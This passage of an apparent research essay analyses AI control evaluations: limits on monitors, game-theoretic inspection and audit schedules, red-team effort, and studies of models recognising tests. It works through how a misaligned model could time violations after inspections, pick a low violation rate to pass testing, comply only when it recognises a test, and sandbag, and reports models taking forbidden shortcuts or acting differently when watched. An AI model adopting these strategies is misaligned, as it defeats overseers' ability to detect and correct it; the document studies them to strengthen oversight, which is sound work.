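The limit in the company's example is about 0.76, and the best possible monitor reaches about 0.68. An area above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55 under this formula.

These limits loosen when the monitor can see more records. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the TV between two possible sources quickly approaches 1 as the number of independent records from the same source grows. With 50 summaries that were either all from harmful changes or all from harmless ones, a bound in the Carnegie Mellon notes implies that the best monitor would have a balanced accuracy above 94%. The company can't count on this, because a model that makes one harmful change among 50 leaves only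 one harmful record.

TV also depends on what the testers count as harm. If the harm is a flaw in the code and the monitor can read all the code, the same record can't be harmful in one case and harmless in another. TV is then 1, and a perfect monitor is possible in principle, though a weaker model may not recognise the flaw. But if the harm is revealing another customer's address, the reply may look the same whoever the address belongs to, and TV can then be 0. The monitor would need other information, such as the customer's file.

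### Three reasons a monitor falls short

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, divides the distance between a monitor's balanced accuracy and 100% into three parts. One part is due to what the record can't show. Another is due to what the monitor doesn't know, and the remainder to evidence that it could recognise but fails to use. If TV′ is the largest difference that a monitor could find with the knowledge it has, the parts add up as follows:

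1 − balanced accuracy = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − TV′) + (½ + ½TV′ − balanced accuracy)

In the company's example, TV is 0.30, so the record accounts for 35 points of the shortfall. Suppose the monitor lacks the background information about the company's systems needed to tell a new network connection from a routine edit. It can then use only the differences for login code and removed checks, which add up to 15 points, so TV′ is 0.15 and the missing information accounts for another 7.5 points. If the monitor's measured balanced accuracy is 54%, the remaining 3.5 points are due to evidence it could have used but didn't.

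Each part has a different remedy. To reduce the 35 points, the company has to give the monitor a fuller record. It could reduce the 7.5 points by describing its network to the monitor or by using a more knowledgeable monitor. Clearer instructions may be enough for the last 3.5 points.

### An experiment with a known limit

Testers seldom know the TV distance for real work, so Xu built an artificial task in which it is known exactly. A user of a service with many customers asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an AI assistant states one. The monitor must block the exchange if the detail belongs to another customer and approve it otherwise.

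The experiment covers 40 kinds of detail, which Xu calls domains, each with four interchangeable values. In the hardest version, a fair coin flip decides which of two values belongs to the user and which to the other customer, so leaks and correct answers look exactly alike and TV is 0. In the easiest version, the leaked value is always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and TV is 1. Mixing the two versions in different proportions gives any TV in between.

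Xu tested nine language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value was on the list for that kind of detail. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested on both versions, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. When TV was 0, the instruction made no real difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the proof implies.

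The models presumably knew that a blood type isn't an address, so Xu attributes the whole gap in the easiest version to evidence they failed to use. To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, Xu ran a separate test in which only someone who knew which value the experiment had singled out could detect leaks. The models had no way of knowing this value and averaged 49.8%, even though TV was again 1.

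The exact construction mattered because Xu's first version was biased. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two language models had agreed that nobody could spot a leak from the record alone. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not due to a lack of capability, both because of the effect of the added instruction and because more capable models didn't clearly do better. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the gap was 0.15, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 71% of the time. But Xu acknowledges that, with nine models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship. More capable models could still have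 a moderate advantage.

I find the result about the instruction more convincing than the conclusion about capability. A more capable model might think of the check without being told. Xu also limited the answers to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked only for a verdict, so the models had no room to reason in writing. And the original instructions asked whether the exchange was "safe to release", so a model could have noticed the blood type and taken it for a harmless mistake.

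Asking the models for a verdict instead of a suspicion score may also have made them look worse. Some gave the same verdict on almost every record, which produces a balanced accuracy of about 50%. If asked for a score, such a model might still rate most leaks as more suspicious than most correct answers. A blue team could then make it useful by choosing a better threshold, but this can't be tested with only one verdict per record.

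A single author ran the experiment on an artificial task, and the newest model in it dates from 2025. The leaks were also random, whereas an untrusted model might deliberately make harmful work look ordinary. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how well current models would monitor a capable adversary. The experiment does show that a monitor can miss evidence it would recognise if told what to look for.

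The company can check its own monitor for the same problem without knowing TV, by rerunning it on the same records with more specific instructions or comparing it with a simple program. If either improves balanced accuracy by 10 points, and the test is large enough to rule out luck, the original monitor was missing evidence in the records worth at least 10 points. If neither helps, either the records don't contain that evidence or the company hasn't yet found the right instructions.

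## The evaluation as a game between overseer and model

The leaks in Xu's experiment were random, but an untrusted model with a harmful goal can choose what to submit and when. Its best choice and the overseer's best safeguards depend on each other. Game theory, which studies such decisions, gives a precise meaning to the "worst case" that a safety score is supposed to measure.

### Who moves first and what each side sees

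The overseer moves first. The blue team fixes a protocol, and the red team studies it before choosing an attack. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or *Stackelberg* game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives two conditions for such a game: the leader can't go back on its choice, and the follower sees that choice before making its own.

Testers accept that the order of play favours the red team because a model might learn the protocol, either by reading a description of it or by working it out from which of its earlier changes the engineers sent back. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using Stackelberg games to plan AI oversight. They assume that an attacker sees the whole auditing policy. They concede that this will rarely happen, but defend the assumption as conservative, since a policy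 that works when part of it leaks will probably work in milder conditions too.

The order also makes the safety score easier to interpret. If the blue team could revise its protocol after seeing each attack, it would block that attack, and the score would not measure how well the protocol stops new ones.

The red team doesn't see the results of the protocol's random choices, though. Conitzer points out that announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors is a bad idea, while announcing that you will choose each option with a probability of one-third does no harm, because the opponent still doesn't know which option you will draw. In the same way, the imaginary software company could tell its model that the engineers review 2% of changes at random, as long as the model can't find out which ones.

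The overseer sees the model's outputs, the monitor's suspicion scores and the results of any reviews, but not the model's aims or any harm in work that nobody checked.

Griffin and colleagues formalised control evaluations in 2024 as leader-follower games with partial observation and two objectives. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014) had already used such games to model a liquid-egg factory, whose manager wants to run the plant well while an attacker tries to contaminate the product. Once the manager fixes a policy, the attacker doesn't have to guess what the manager will do, so finding the best response is an ordinary planning problem. The paper's method solves that problem for each candidate policy, scores the policy against the attacker's best response, and keeps the policies that no other policy beats on every objective. A control evaluation works similarly, except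 that a red team searches for the best response by hand and may not find it.

### Two objectives and two possible models

The overseer's problem can be written as

maximise, over protocols *P*, the lowest value of safety(*P*, *a*) over all attacks *a*

subject to usefulness(*P*) ≥ *u*

Here *u* is the least usefulness that the company will accept. If a protocol stops 75% of one kind of attack and 40% of another, its worst-case safety is 40%, however rare the second kind might be in practice. The weighted version is

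maximise *w* × (lowest safety over all attacks) + (1 − *w*) × usefulness(*P*)

In both versions the attack affects only safety, because the usefulness score comes from a model that works honestly. The red team is therefore trying to minimise what the blue team is trying to maximise, which makes the game *zero-sum*. Conitzer uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 to show that in such a game, if both sides may randomise, the overseer can guarantee the same average result whether it commits to a strategy first or both sides move at once. So the blue team loses nothing by revealing its protocol, provided that it has chosen the best randomised strategy and keeps the random draws secret.

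The overseer also doesn't know whether the model is normal or adversarial, which game theorists call uncertainty about the other player's *type*.

Could the overseer learn the type by watching? Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the model is adversarial, and that an adversarial model would make one attempt a week, which the monitor would catch 75% of the time. After a week without a catch, Bayes' theorem gives

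(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

But if an adversarial model would have behaved perfectly that week while waiting for a better opportunity, the probability is still 10%. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes this kind of updating in a game where a human and an AI system each know something the other doesn't, and both learn only from what becomes public. The game doesn't include a possible saboteur, who would have a reason to make the public evidence look innocent.

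### An inspection game

In an *inspection game*, unlike the cases so far, the model has something to lose. Suppose that inspecting an output always catches and prevents a violation. The model gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if the overseer catches it. The overseer loses 0.2 for each inspection and 5 for each missed violation.

| | Model behaves | Model violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | Overseer −0.2, model 0 | Overseer −0.2, model −4 |
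| Overseer doesn't inspect | Overseer 0, model 0 | Overseer −5, model +1 |

If the overseer always inspects, the model follows the rules and the inspections are wasted. If the overseer therefore stops inspecting, the model breaks the rules, and inspecting would have been better. So no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only stable outcome, or *Nash equilibrium*, both sides randomise, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

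Let *y* be the probability of inspection. The model is indifferent when violating is worth the same as behaving:

(1 − *y*) × 1 − *y* × 4 = 0, so *y* = 20%

Let *x* be the probability of a violation. The overseer is indifferent when an inspection costs the same as the harm it can expect from not inspecting:

0.2 = *x* × 5, so *x* = 4%

Now suppose the penalty rises from 4 to 9. The model's equation becomes (1 − *y*) − 9*y* = 0, and the inspection rate falls to 10%. The overseer's equation doesn't contain the penalty, so violations stay at 4%. Because the overseer inspects less often, more violations succeed, and the share of outputs that cause harm rises from 3.2% (4% × 80%) to 3.6% (4% × 90%).

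To reduce violations in this equilibrium, the overseer has to change its own costs. Lowering the cost of an inspection from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce violations to 2%.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, derive the general formulas, which seem to imply that harsher sentences don't reduce crime. They address this puzzle by dropping the assumption that everyone calculates perfectly. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better, and chance eventually eliminates one of the options in each group. Penalties then tend to eliminate crime if they are either high or only slightly larger than the gain from it, while those in between work worst. If inspectors are extremely scarce, the size of the penalty again makes no difference.

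This shows that the effect of a penalty depends on how each side adapts. It doesn't predict how an untrusted model would behave, because copies of an AI model don't learn by imitating their neighbours.

### What commitment changes

The overseer in the equilibrium above decides about each inspection as it goes along, so it cuts back when violations are rare. Suppose instead that it commits to inspecting 21% of outputs, and that the model knows this. A violation is now worth

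0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05

The model does better by behaving every time. The overseer inspects only slightly more often than before, but violations fall from 4% to zero and the overseer's loss falls from 0.2 per output to 0.042 (21% × 0.2).

A larger penalty now helps too. With a penalty of 9, the overseer needs to inspect only slightly more than 10% of outputs to deter the model, which roughly halves the cost again. The company in the running example can review 2% of its changes. Choosing them at random would deter the model only if the penalty were more than 49 times the gain.

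Commitment helps here, though it made no difference in the zero-sum game, because the penalty hurts the model without benefiting the overseer. Both sides therefore share an interest in avoiding violations that the overseer would catch. Conitzer shows that the best randomised commitment never leaves a leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The example uses 21% to avoid relying on that assumption, since at exactly 20% the model has no reason to prefer behaving.

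The commitment has to be binding. Once the model behaves, every inspection finds nothing, and the overseer could save 0.2 by skipping one. An announcement alone won't deter a model that expects the overseer to skip inspections. The company would need a way to enforce the commitment, such as software that selects changes at random and holds each one until an engineer signs it off.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove related results about auditing people who claim benefits or apply for credit. In their model, an agency commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, an audit always exposes a false claim, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. Even though the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency, raising penalties or making audits cheaper can only help the agency, which is not true in the inspection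 game without commitment.

They also show that an exactly optimal policy may not exist, although their algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired. The inspection game can lack an optimal policy too. If the model violates whenever it is indifferent, the overseer must inspect more than 20% of the time to deter violations, but for any rate above 20% there is a lower one that still deters them.

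One of their theorems seems less likely to carry over to AI. It shows that, under their assumptions, an agency does no better by adjusting its audits after seeing the overall pattern of claims than by fixing the audit probabilities in advance. This depends partly on there being so many claimants that no individual can change the pattern, but a single untrusted model that writes all of a company's code can easily change it. Their agency also collects the fines, while a software company has no equivalent income from catching its model.

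### Why the worst case takes no credit for deterrence

If being caught costs the model nothing, a violation is worth

(1 − *y*) × 1 + *y* × 0 = 1 − *y*

If the model loses nothing when it is caught, its expected payoff from attempting harm is positive unless the overseer inspects everything, so it always attempts harm. The red team in a control evaluation plays this version of the game, because it loses nothing when the monitor stops its attack.

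When the overseer inspects 21% of outputs, the penalty deters the model and no harm occurs. A worst-case evaluation would still give this protocol a safety score of 21%, because the red team would attempt harm every time and fail only when the overseer inspected the output.

The main argument for this pessimism is that nobody knows the model's payoffs. The 20% figure came from assuming a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. If the gain were 10, the overseer would have to inspect more than 71% of outputs (10 ÷ 14), and a company that had committed to 21% would not deter the model. It's also unclear what would count as a penalty. The company could retrain the model or shut it down, but a model that expected to be replaced next month anyway might have little to lose. A worst-case score avoids these questions because the testers only have to observe whether harm occurred.

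This pessimism leads to extra review and lost usefulness. A company that required 90% safety and relied on random inspection would have to inspect 900 of its 1,000 weekly changes. If the penalty worked as in the example, 210 would be enough. Assuming the worst case can also distort comparisons between protocols, because it leaves out the main benefit of any safeguard that works by discouraging attempts.

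*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments with inspection games in which higher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but also affected offenders more than it predicts. People also don't always exploit a defence as well as the theory assumes. In experiments described in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), human attackers saw only a few examples of a defender's behaviour, and a defence strategy designed around their biases did better than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues list guarantees against weaker, more realistic attackers as an open problem.

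Unlike control evaluations, *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes safety depend on the AI system voluntarily submitting to oversight. The system chooses between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing, and the human can intervene only if the system asks. This may be a reasonable model of a cooperative system, but a hostile one would avoid oversight by not asking.

For a safety score, the better default is the pessimistic assumption that penalties will not deter the model, because the evidence on deterrence comes from people and an AI model's payoffs are guesses. If the red team found the best attack, the score is then a lower bound on safety rather than a forecast. A developer who believes that penalties would deter its model could argue for this separately, for example by varying the announced inspection rate and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. But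 the model might behave differently if it recognised the experiment.

A worst-case evaluation that ignores deterrence but allows several attempts can still count the benefit of suspending the model. If the company suspends the model when the monitor catches it, that prevents further attempts even if the threat of suspension doesn't deter the model.

### Limited audits over unequal targets

The inspection game treats all outputs alike, but a flaw in payment code may matter more than one on a web page. *Stackelberg security games* account for such differences. In the standard form, described by Kim and colleagues, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and an attacker who knows how likely each target is to be covered picks one. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender had covered it. American agencies have used such games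 to schedule air marshals, coast guard patrols and security at Los Angeles International Airport.

Suppose that the company's engineers have time to review only one of three changes, and that a review always catches a flaw. The loss from a missed flaw would be 10 in the payment code, 5 in the login code and 1 on the website. The model acts to maximize the expected loss.

| Review plan | Payments | Login | Website | Largest expected loss |
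|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.7 |
| Always payments | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Best mixture | 67% | 33% | 0% | 3.3 |

The best mixture makes the two valuable targets equally attractive to the model, with an expected value of about 3.3 each (10 × ⅓ and 5 × ⅔). If the engineers reviewed the payment code any more often, the model would switch to the login code. They can leave the website unprotected because even guaranteed success there is worth only 1.

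An ordinary safety score would rank these plans differently. It counts every successful attempt equally, so a red team would put its flaw on the website every time. The best mixture would then score 0%, and equal chances would score 33%. If some harms are much worse than others, the testers have to weight each harm or report a separate score for each.

A defender may also doubt that the attacker knows the probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that this often doesn't affect the choice of strategy. If any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them, every optimal strategy for a defender who moves first is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for one who moves at the same time as the attacker. This condition holds for the three code changes, but it could fail if, for example, an engineer could only review changes in whole packages.

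Random reviews can also protect against a model that has learned what the monitor looks for. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by warnings, so that AI agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But the protection is slight when the company can review few changes. If it uses 15 of its 20 weekly reviews on the most suspicious changes and picks the other 5 at random from the remaining 985, a harmful change that avoids suspicion has about a 0.5% chance of review.

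In their paper, Kim and colleagues set out research directions and report no experiments. They acknowledge that the payoffs would be difficult to estimate in practice, and that many language model tasks consist of linked steps that don't divide neatly into separate targets.

### Audits over several steps

When the work continues over time, the model may be able to see that an inspection has already happened. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them as they happen. The inspector discovers a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens, and the game ends if he discovers one.

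If the overseer can inspect once in a five-day week and the model intends one violation, with the same payoffs as before (a gain of 1 and a loss of 4), von Stengel's formulas give an inspection probability of 1/9 for each of the first four days and 5/9 for the last. The probability is higher on the last day because the model can wait for the inspection to pass. If the overseer inspects on Tuesday, for example, the model can commit a violation on Wednesday without being caught.

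The model's expected gain against this schedule is 4/9, or about 0.44. If it violates on Monday, for example, it gains 1 with probability 8/9 and loses 4 with probability 1/9. Commitment helps less than it did in the single-step game. Von Stengel shows that when the inspector commits, the other side complies as long as inspections remain. In this example, the model would wait until after the inspection to violate, which it could do in 44% of weeks.

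If the model couldn't see the inspections, the company could choose the day evenly at random. Any single violation would then face a 20% chance of inspection, so its expected value would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, and slightly more inspection would deter the model altogether. Hiding the inspections therefore helps the company considerably, though it might have to delay every change equally so that a delay doesn't reveal which one the engineers are reading.

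The best schedule also depends on whether the penalty counts. If it doesn't, the red team could make its one attempt on any of the first four days and succeed 8 times out of 9 against the schedule above. A schedule that gave each day the same probability would limit it to 8 times out of 10. A blue team that designed its protocol to deter the model could therefore get a worse safety score than one that ignored deterrence.

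Von Stengel proves that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violation would have gained. An overseer who can't tell what it missed can then still follow the best schedule. If the penalties aren't proportional, the inspector may need information he doesn't have.

### When the auditor has incentives too

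Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to training AI models. One model, the solver, answers a question and may gain from a persuasive wrong answer. Another, the auditor, gains reward for catching errors but loses reward for each audit and each false alarm. As in the game above, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards.

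The formula extends to audits that make mistakes. The solver's incentive to behave then depends on the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With the payoffs used earlier, an audit that detected 75% of violations and wrongly punished 5% of honest work would require an inspection rate of 20% ÷ (0.75 − 0.05), or about 29%.

When audits carry a penalty and catching errors earns a reward, the game has no equilibrium with fixed choices, and training won't generally settle on the one with randomised choices. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver wrote Python programs or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that a faulty program would fail. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. A separate program chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well each had recently worked.

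After 80 rounds of the adaptive method, wrong programs had fallen from 62% to 29% of the solver's responses on tasks held back from training. The share stayed at about 60% under each of the fixed reward schemes. On a different benchmark, the adaptive method also produced fewer wrong programs (57%, against 84% for one of the fixed schemes), but it solved fewer tasks overall because the solver declined to answer much more often. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain part of the differences.

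In one of the runs with fixed rewards, auditing had collapsed by round 46, with the auditor declining to test 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had become more competent, so looking for errors no longer earned rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's responses to the held-back tasks were still wrong at the end. The reward scheme probably contributed, because it didn't penalize the auditor for staying silent about a faulty program but deducted up to 2 points for a bad test.

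The experiment is only indirect evidence about control evaluations because the solver's errors weren't deliberate sabotage and both models kept learning, while a control evaluation tests a fixed model against a fixed protocol. The closest parallel may be with the people who run the protocol. A company's managers may be tempted to cut the audit budget after a year of audits that find nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues propose and analyse a remedy but don't test it. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a hidden random sample of the rest, so every answer has some chance of review even if the auditor flags nothing. The auditor can lose reward when the judge finds an error in that sample. Random review deters the solver only if the solver's penalty is large enough relative to its gain and falls on wrong answers more often than on correct ones.

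## How strong the red team is, and whether the model knows it is tested

Worst-case safety describes how a protocol performs against the best possible attack, but a red team can report only the best attack it found. Suppose the imaginary company's red team finds a strategy that succeeds 30% of the time and misses another that would succeed 60% of the time. The measured safety score is 70%, while worst-case safety is 40%. In general,

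lowest safety over the attacks tried ≥ lowest safety over all attacks

Sampling error aside, a measured safety score is therefore an upper bound on worst-case safety. Deployment may still be safer than both the score and the worst case, because the model may be harmless.

### Success against effort

Testers should report the red team's effort with the score, since the score depends on how hard the team looked. Pistillo and Stix recommend committing to a maximum number of failures over a stated number of trials and hours, which covers one level of effort. A curve showing the best success rate found at several levels of effort is more informative. Suppose the best strategy the company's red team has found works 12% of the time after 5 days, 22% after 10 days and 30% after 20 days, and the team finds nothing better in another 20 days.

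The rising part of the curve is strong evidence, because the later results prove that the company would have reported too high a safety score, 88%, if it had stopped after 5 days.

The flat part of the curve is much weaker evidence. If each extra day had an independent 10% chance of producing a better strategy, the red team would still go 20 days without finding one about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Ruling out a 10% daily chance with 95% confidence would take 29 days without a better strategy. Even then, the result would cover only strategies that this team might find by searching in the same way. If the best attack requires knowledge of cryptography and nobody on the team has any, the curve will stay flat however long they work. A second team with different skills, or with more access to the system, is a better check than another month of work by the first.

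Hours are also a poor measure of red-team effort when software does the searching. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for failures in its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, and they don't show how often the failures happen in real use.

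### Picking the best of 20 strategies

Luck can make the best attack look better than it is. Suppose the red team tries 20 strategies, each of which truly succeeds 10% of the time, and gives each one 50 trials. A typical strategy succeeds 5 times. The chance that a particular one succeeds 9 times or more is only 5.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − 0.942²⁰ ≈ 70%

On average, the best of the 20 succeeds about 9 times, or 18%. The company would then report a safety score of 82% when the correct figure for these attacks is 90%. This error makes the protocol look less safe than it is. Missing an attack has the opposite effect, but the company can't count on the two errors cancelling out, because it doesn't know how much the missed attacks change the score.

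The remedy is to score the winning strategy again on new trials, preferably with tasks that the red team didn't use in its search. It should succeed in about 5 of 50 new trials, but that result is compatible with true rates from about 3% to 22%. With 50 successes in 500 trials, the range narrows to about 8% to 13%.

Retesting only the winner can miss the best strategy when the strategies differ in strength. If one of the 20 succeeds 20% of the time and the rest 10%, the better one finishes alone in first place only about 53% of the time. The red team should therefore retest the top five or so, then score the best of those on a third set of trials. The blue team can also overestimate its results. If it tries many settings against one fixed set of attacks and keeps the safest, its safety score will be too high until it repeats the test.

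### Testing a model that can choose how to behave

The company could use the untrusted model as the red team. The model might find attacks that no engineer would, and it could run thousands of trials. But the safety score would then depend on the model attacking as well as it can. The model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If it succeeded in only 10% of trials when it could have succeeded in 60%, the company would report 90% safety instead of 40%.

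Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use game theory to work out what a test can reveal about a model that may choose its behaviour with the test in mind. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If the company sees no violations, meaning deliberate security flaws, it then uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% probability that the model is misaligned.

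A strategic misaligned model can choose its violation rate, so passing every test is less conclusive than it would be if the rate were fixed. At a fixed rate of 1%, the model's chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and a pass would be almost conclusive. In one version of the example, the model can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier cases, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*. It therefore has to choose one violation probability, *p*, and apply it everywhere.

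The misaligned model's payoff is 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. In deployment, each violation is worth 1 and each honest output is worth *u*. When *u* is 0, the model maximises

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The first factor is the chance of passing all the tests, and the second is the expected number of violations afterwards. Their product is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. At that value, the model passes all the tests 37% of the time and, when it passes, goes on to cause about 10 violations on average.

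The randomness comes from the lack of memory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a single decision-maker who remembers everything never needs to randomise, but one with imperfect recall may have to. Here, the model would gain nothing by always complying and would fail the first test if it always violated.

If the model can recognise every test, it can comply in all of them and violate in all 10,000 uses. The three cases compare as follows, with the last column calculated by Bayes' theorem from the starting probability of 50%:

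| Misaligned model | Chance of passing | Violations in use after a pass | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% violation rate | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Chooses its rate, can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the last case, the company has learned nothing. In the middle case, a tenfold increase to 10,000 tests would leave the chance of passing at 37%, because the model would lower its violation rate to match. The extra tests would still be useful, because the expected number of violations after a pass would fall from 10 to 1.

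These numbers depend heavily on *u*. If an honest output were worth even a thousandth as much as a violation, the model would do best by never violating. If each honest output lost the model a tenth of what a violation gained it, the model would violate about 9% of the time and almost certainly fail. The 37% therefore illustrates the reasoning and is not a forecast.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) present the formal model behind the example in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. They prove that a tester who commits to a testing policy can, with enough tests, either catch or restrain misaligned models as reliably as desired. A tester who can't commit benefits from testing only if the AI has imperfect recall.

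Real models will probably fall between the last two rows of the table, recognising some tests but not others. For such models, Kovařík and colleagues show that if unmistakable signs of real use are common enough, a misaligned model may do best by complying in every test, and adding tests achieves nothing. If such signs are rare and tests are easier to recognise, some violations may still show up in testing. All these results also assume that the company notices every violation, and testing can't limit a kind of harm that the testers fail to recognise.

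### How well current models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The study showed the records to 12 language models and asked each model up to five binary questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each record's score was the share of "evaluation" answers, much like a monitor's suspicion score.

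The areas under the resulting ROC curves ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. In all three families of closed models (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model tested did best.

The result depends on which questions the researchers ask. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the area by up to 0.08. Differences in which model had produced the real-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in those records' scores.

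Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. But this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that deliberately underperformed would appear less aware than it was. The records are only a rough guide to control evaluations, because just 98 of the 413 from evaluations involved an AI agent carrying out a task, and the other 315 were chats. The area under the curve also doesn't show how often a model can be almost certain that a case is real, which matters most when clues are partial.

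Researchers have also looked for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this method misses some of it. In 2026, Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in its Claude Mythos 5 model and noted that the model didn't always put this awareness into words.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether recognition matters, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar cases from real use. The test measured whether a model heeded warnings it came across while working. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

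All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The test therefore understated their safety, whereas people usually fear that tests will overstate it. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning included a mention of being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Presumably they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it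 the right or wrong objective moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the real cases only roughly matched the test.

Newer models may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers one obvious trap and one added sentence, which peralice chose because it had been the most telling in earlier tests.

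Some older and smaller models also behave differently depending on what they are told about monitoring. An Indian research team gave 10 models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow, and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

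Researchers can tell a model that it is in a test, or they can suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers did the latter with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. The report on the model, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. But the model may also recognise misuse partly by suspecting that a request isn't genuine, in which case suppressing that suspicion would make it worse at refusing in real use too.

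Awareness of being tested therefore doesn't bias results in one consistent direction, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. More realistic tests help, but only for a time. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Why people play the model's part

Human red teamers are trying to win, so they have no reason to hold back, and the safety score doesn't depend on whether the model would have misbehaved in a test. Ivanov points out that Apollo Research cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. A human red team could still have tested the safeguards around that model.

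Other parts of a control evaluation still depend on how the models behave when tested. The usefulness score comes from the untrusted model's own work, so it will be wrong if the model works better or worse in tests than in use. If the red team uses the untrusted model to help write its attacks, the model can weaken them by sandbagging.

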